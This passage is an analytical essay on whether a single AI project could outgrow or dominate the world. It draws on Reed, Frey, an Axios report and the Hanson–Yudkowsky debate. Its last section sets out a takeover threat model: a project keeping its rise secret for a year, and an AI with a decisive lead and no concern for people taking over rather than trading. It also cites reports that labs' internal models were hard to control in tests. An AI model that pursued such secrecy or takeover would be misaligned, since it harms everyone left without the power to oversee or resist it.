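AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This is the beginning of Yudkowsky's loop, but writing most of the code doesn't mean that AI produces most of the progress. If the tasks still done by humans are essential, they can limit how fast the whole process moves.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not produce an AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. He notes that programmers have left behind vast amounts of code, but people who negotiate treaties or run companies have mostly left descriptions of what they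 did, which are a poor substitute for examples of the work itself.

In Reed's view, an isolated laboratory could not replace the missing experience with simulations, because it could not check them. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one standard test. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will want a product. To get that information, an AI company would have to use its models across the economy, and growth would then depend on everyone who used them.

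This is a stronger version of Hanson's point about isolation, because an isolated project would lose experience as well as revenue. Mathematics is an exception, since a model can check its own proofs. Reed's argument is also less reassuring than he suggests. He thinks AI companies might respond by taking over one industry after another and running the businesses themselves. They would then gain the experience and keep it. Growth would be slower than in an explosion inside a data centre, but it could be just as concentrated.

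A lack of production know-how would hinder an AI project that tried to outgrow the rest of the world. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in the Taipei Times in 2026, points out that delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn the order of the work, the tooling and the way people on the shop floor solved problems from blueprints. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for similar reasons. An AI that had read every document in the world would still lack this knowledge, and Frey doubts that companies could record it all, partly because of European privacy law.

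The same know-how also protects whoever has it. If an AI company built up its own experience of running factories or training enormous models, its rivals could not get that experience by reading either. Ford's visitors did learn a good deal by looking, though, and an AI with cameras and robots might eventually do the same.

A project could also be only partly isolated. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, which draws on more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released, because the models have been hard to control in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Although the motive is safety,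 the economic effect could be similar to UberTool's plan. A company could sell a weaker model to gain revenue and the experience that Hanson and Reed say it needs, while using the stronger one for its own research.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the private models are and how much they speed up research. The report gives no figures for either. If several companies are in the same position, the secrecy may widen the gap between them and everyone else without putting any one of them ahead of the others.

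### Four kinds of success

People who ask whether one AI project could win may mean that it would invent the important things first, keep most of the gain, grow faster than everyone else, or dominate them. A project can do one of these without the others. Google invented the transformer but kept only part of the benefit, and China grew faster than Australia largely by using other people's inventions.

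The argument from serendipity is mainly about who invents something first. Its best form is that nobody can know in advance which accident or odd combination will matter, so most of the important ones will happen outside any single project, however clever. The best reply is that a rich project can buy a large share of the world's attempts, though this reply is stronger for a project that does half the world's research than for one that does a hundredth.

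Luck hardly affects how much of the gain an inventor can keep, because an accidental discovery is as easy to patent or hide as a planned one. Those who doubt that one project could outgrow the rest of the world can cite Nordhaus's low estimate of what innovators keep, and the few months by which open models trail closed ones. The best reply is that neither figure covers a project that has AIs do the research and uses the inventions itself.

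A project can grow faster than the rest of the world without either of these, as long as it uses new ideas better than others do, whoever had them. Serendipity could even help a single agent here, because the agent can read about other people's lucky finds and exploit them sooner. But it has to keep this up for a long time. A project that produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled every year, while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, would take just over ten years to match the rest of the world combined. Hanson would say that everyone else can read and copy as well. Yudkowsky's best answer is that very high returns make even a small lead decisive. In his deliberately absurd example, a discovery takes a project from ordinary to overwhelming in five seconds, so no rival could make the same discovery in time.

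Dominating others depends on power as much as on growth, and the others can resist. When Yudkowsky allowed that an AI's rise might take two years, Hanson remarked that if people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for that long. He also expected an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people to take over rather than trade, because it would gain far more that way. Hanson worried that such talk could be self-fulfilling, because if enough powerful groups believe that the first to succeed will take everything, they will stop the sharing and trading that have kept growth global so far.
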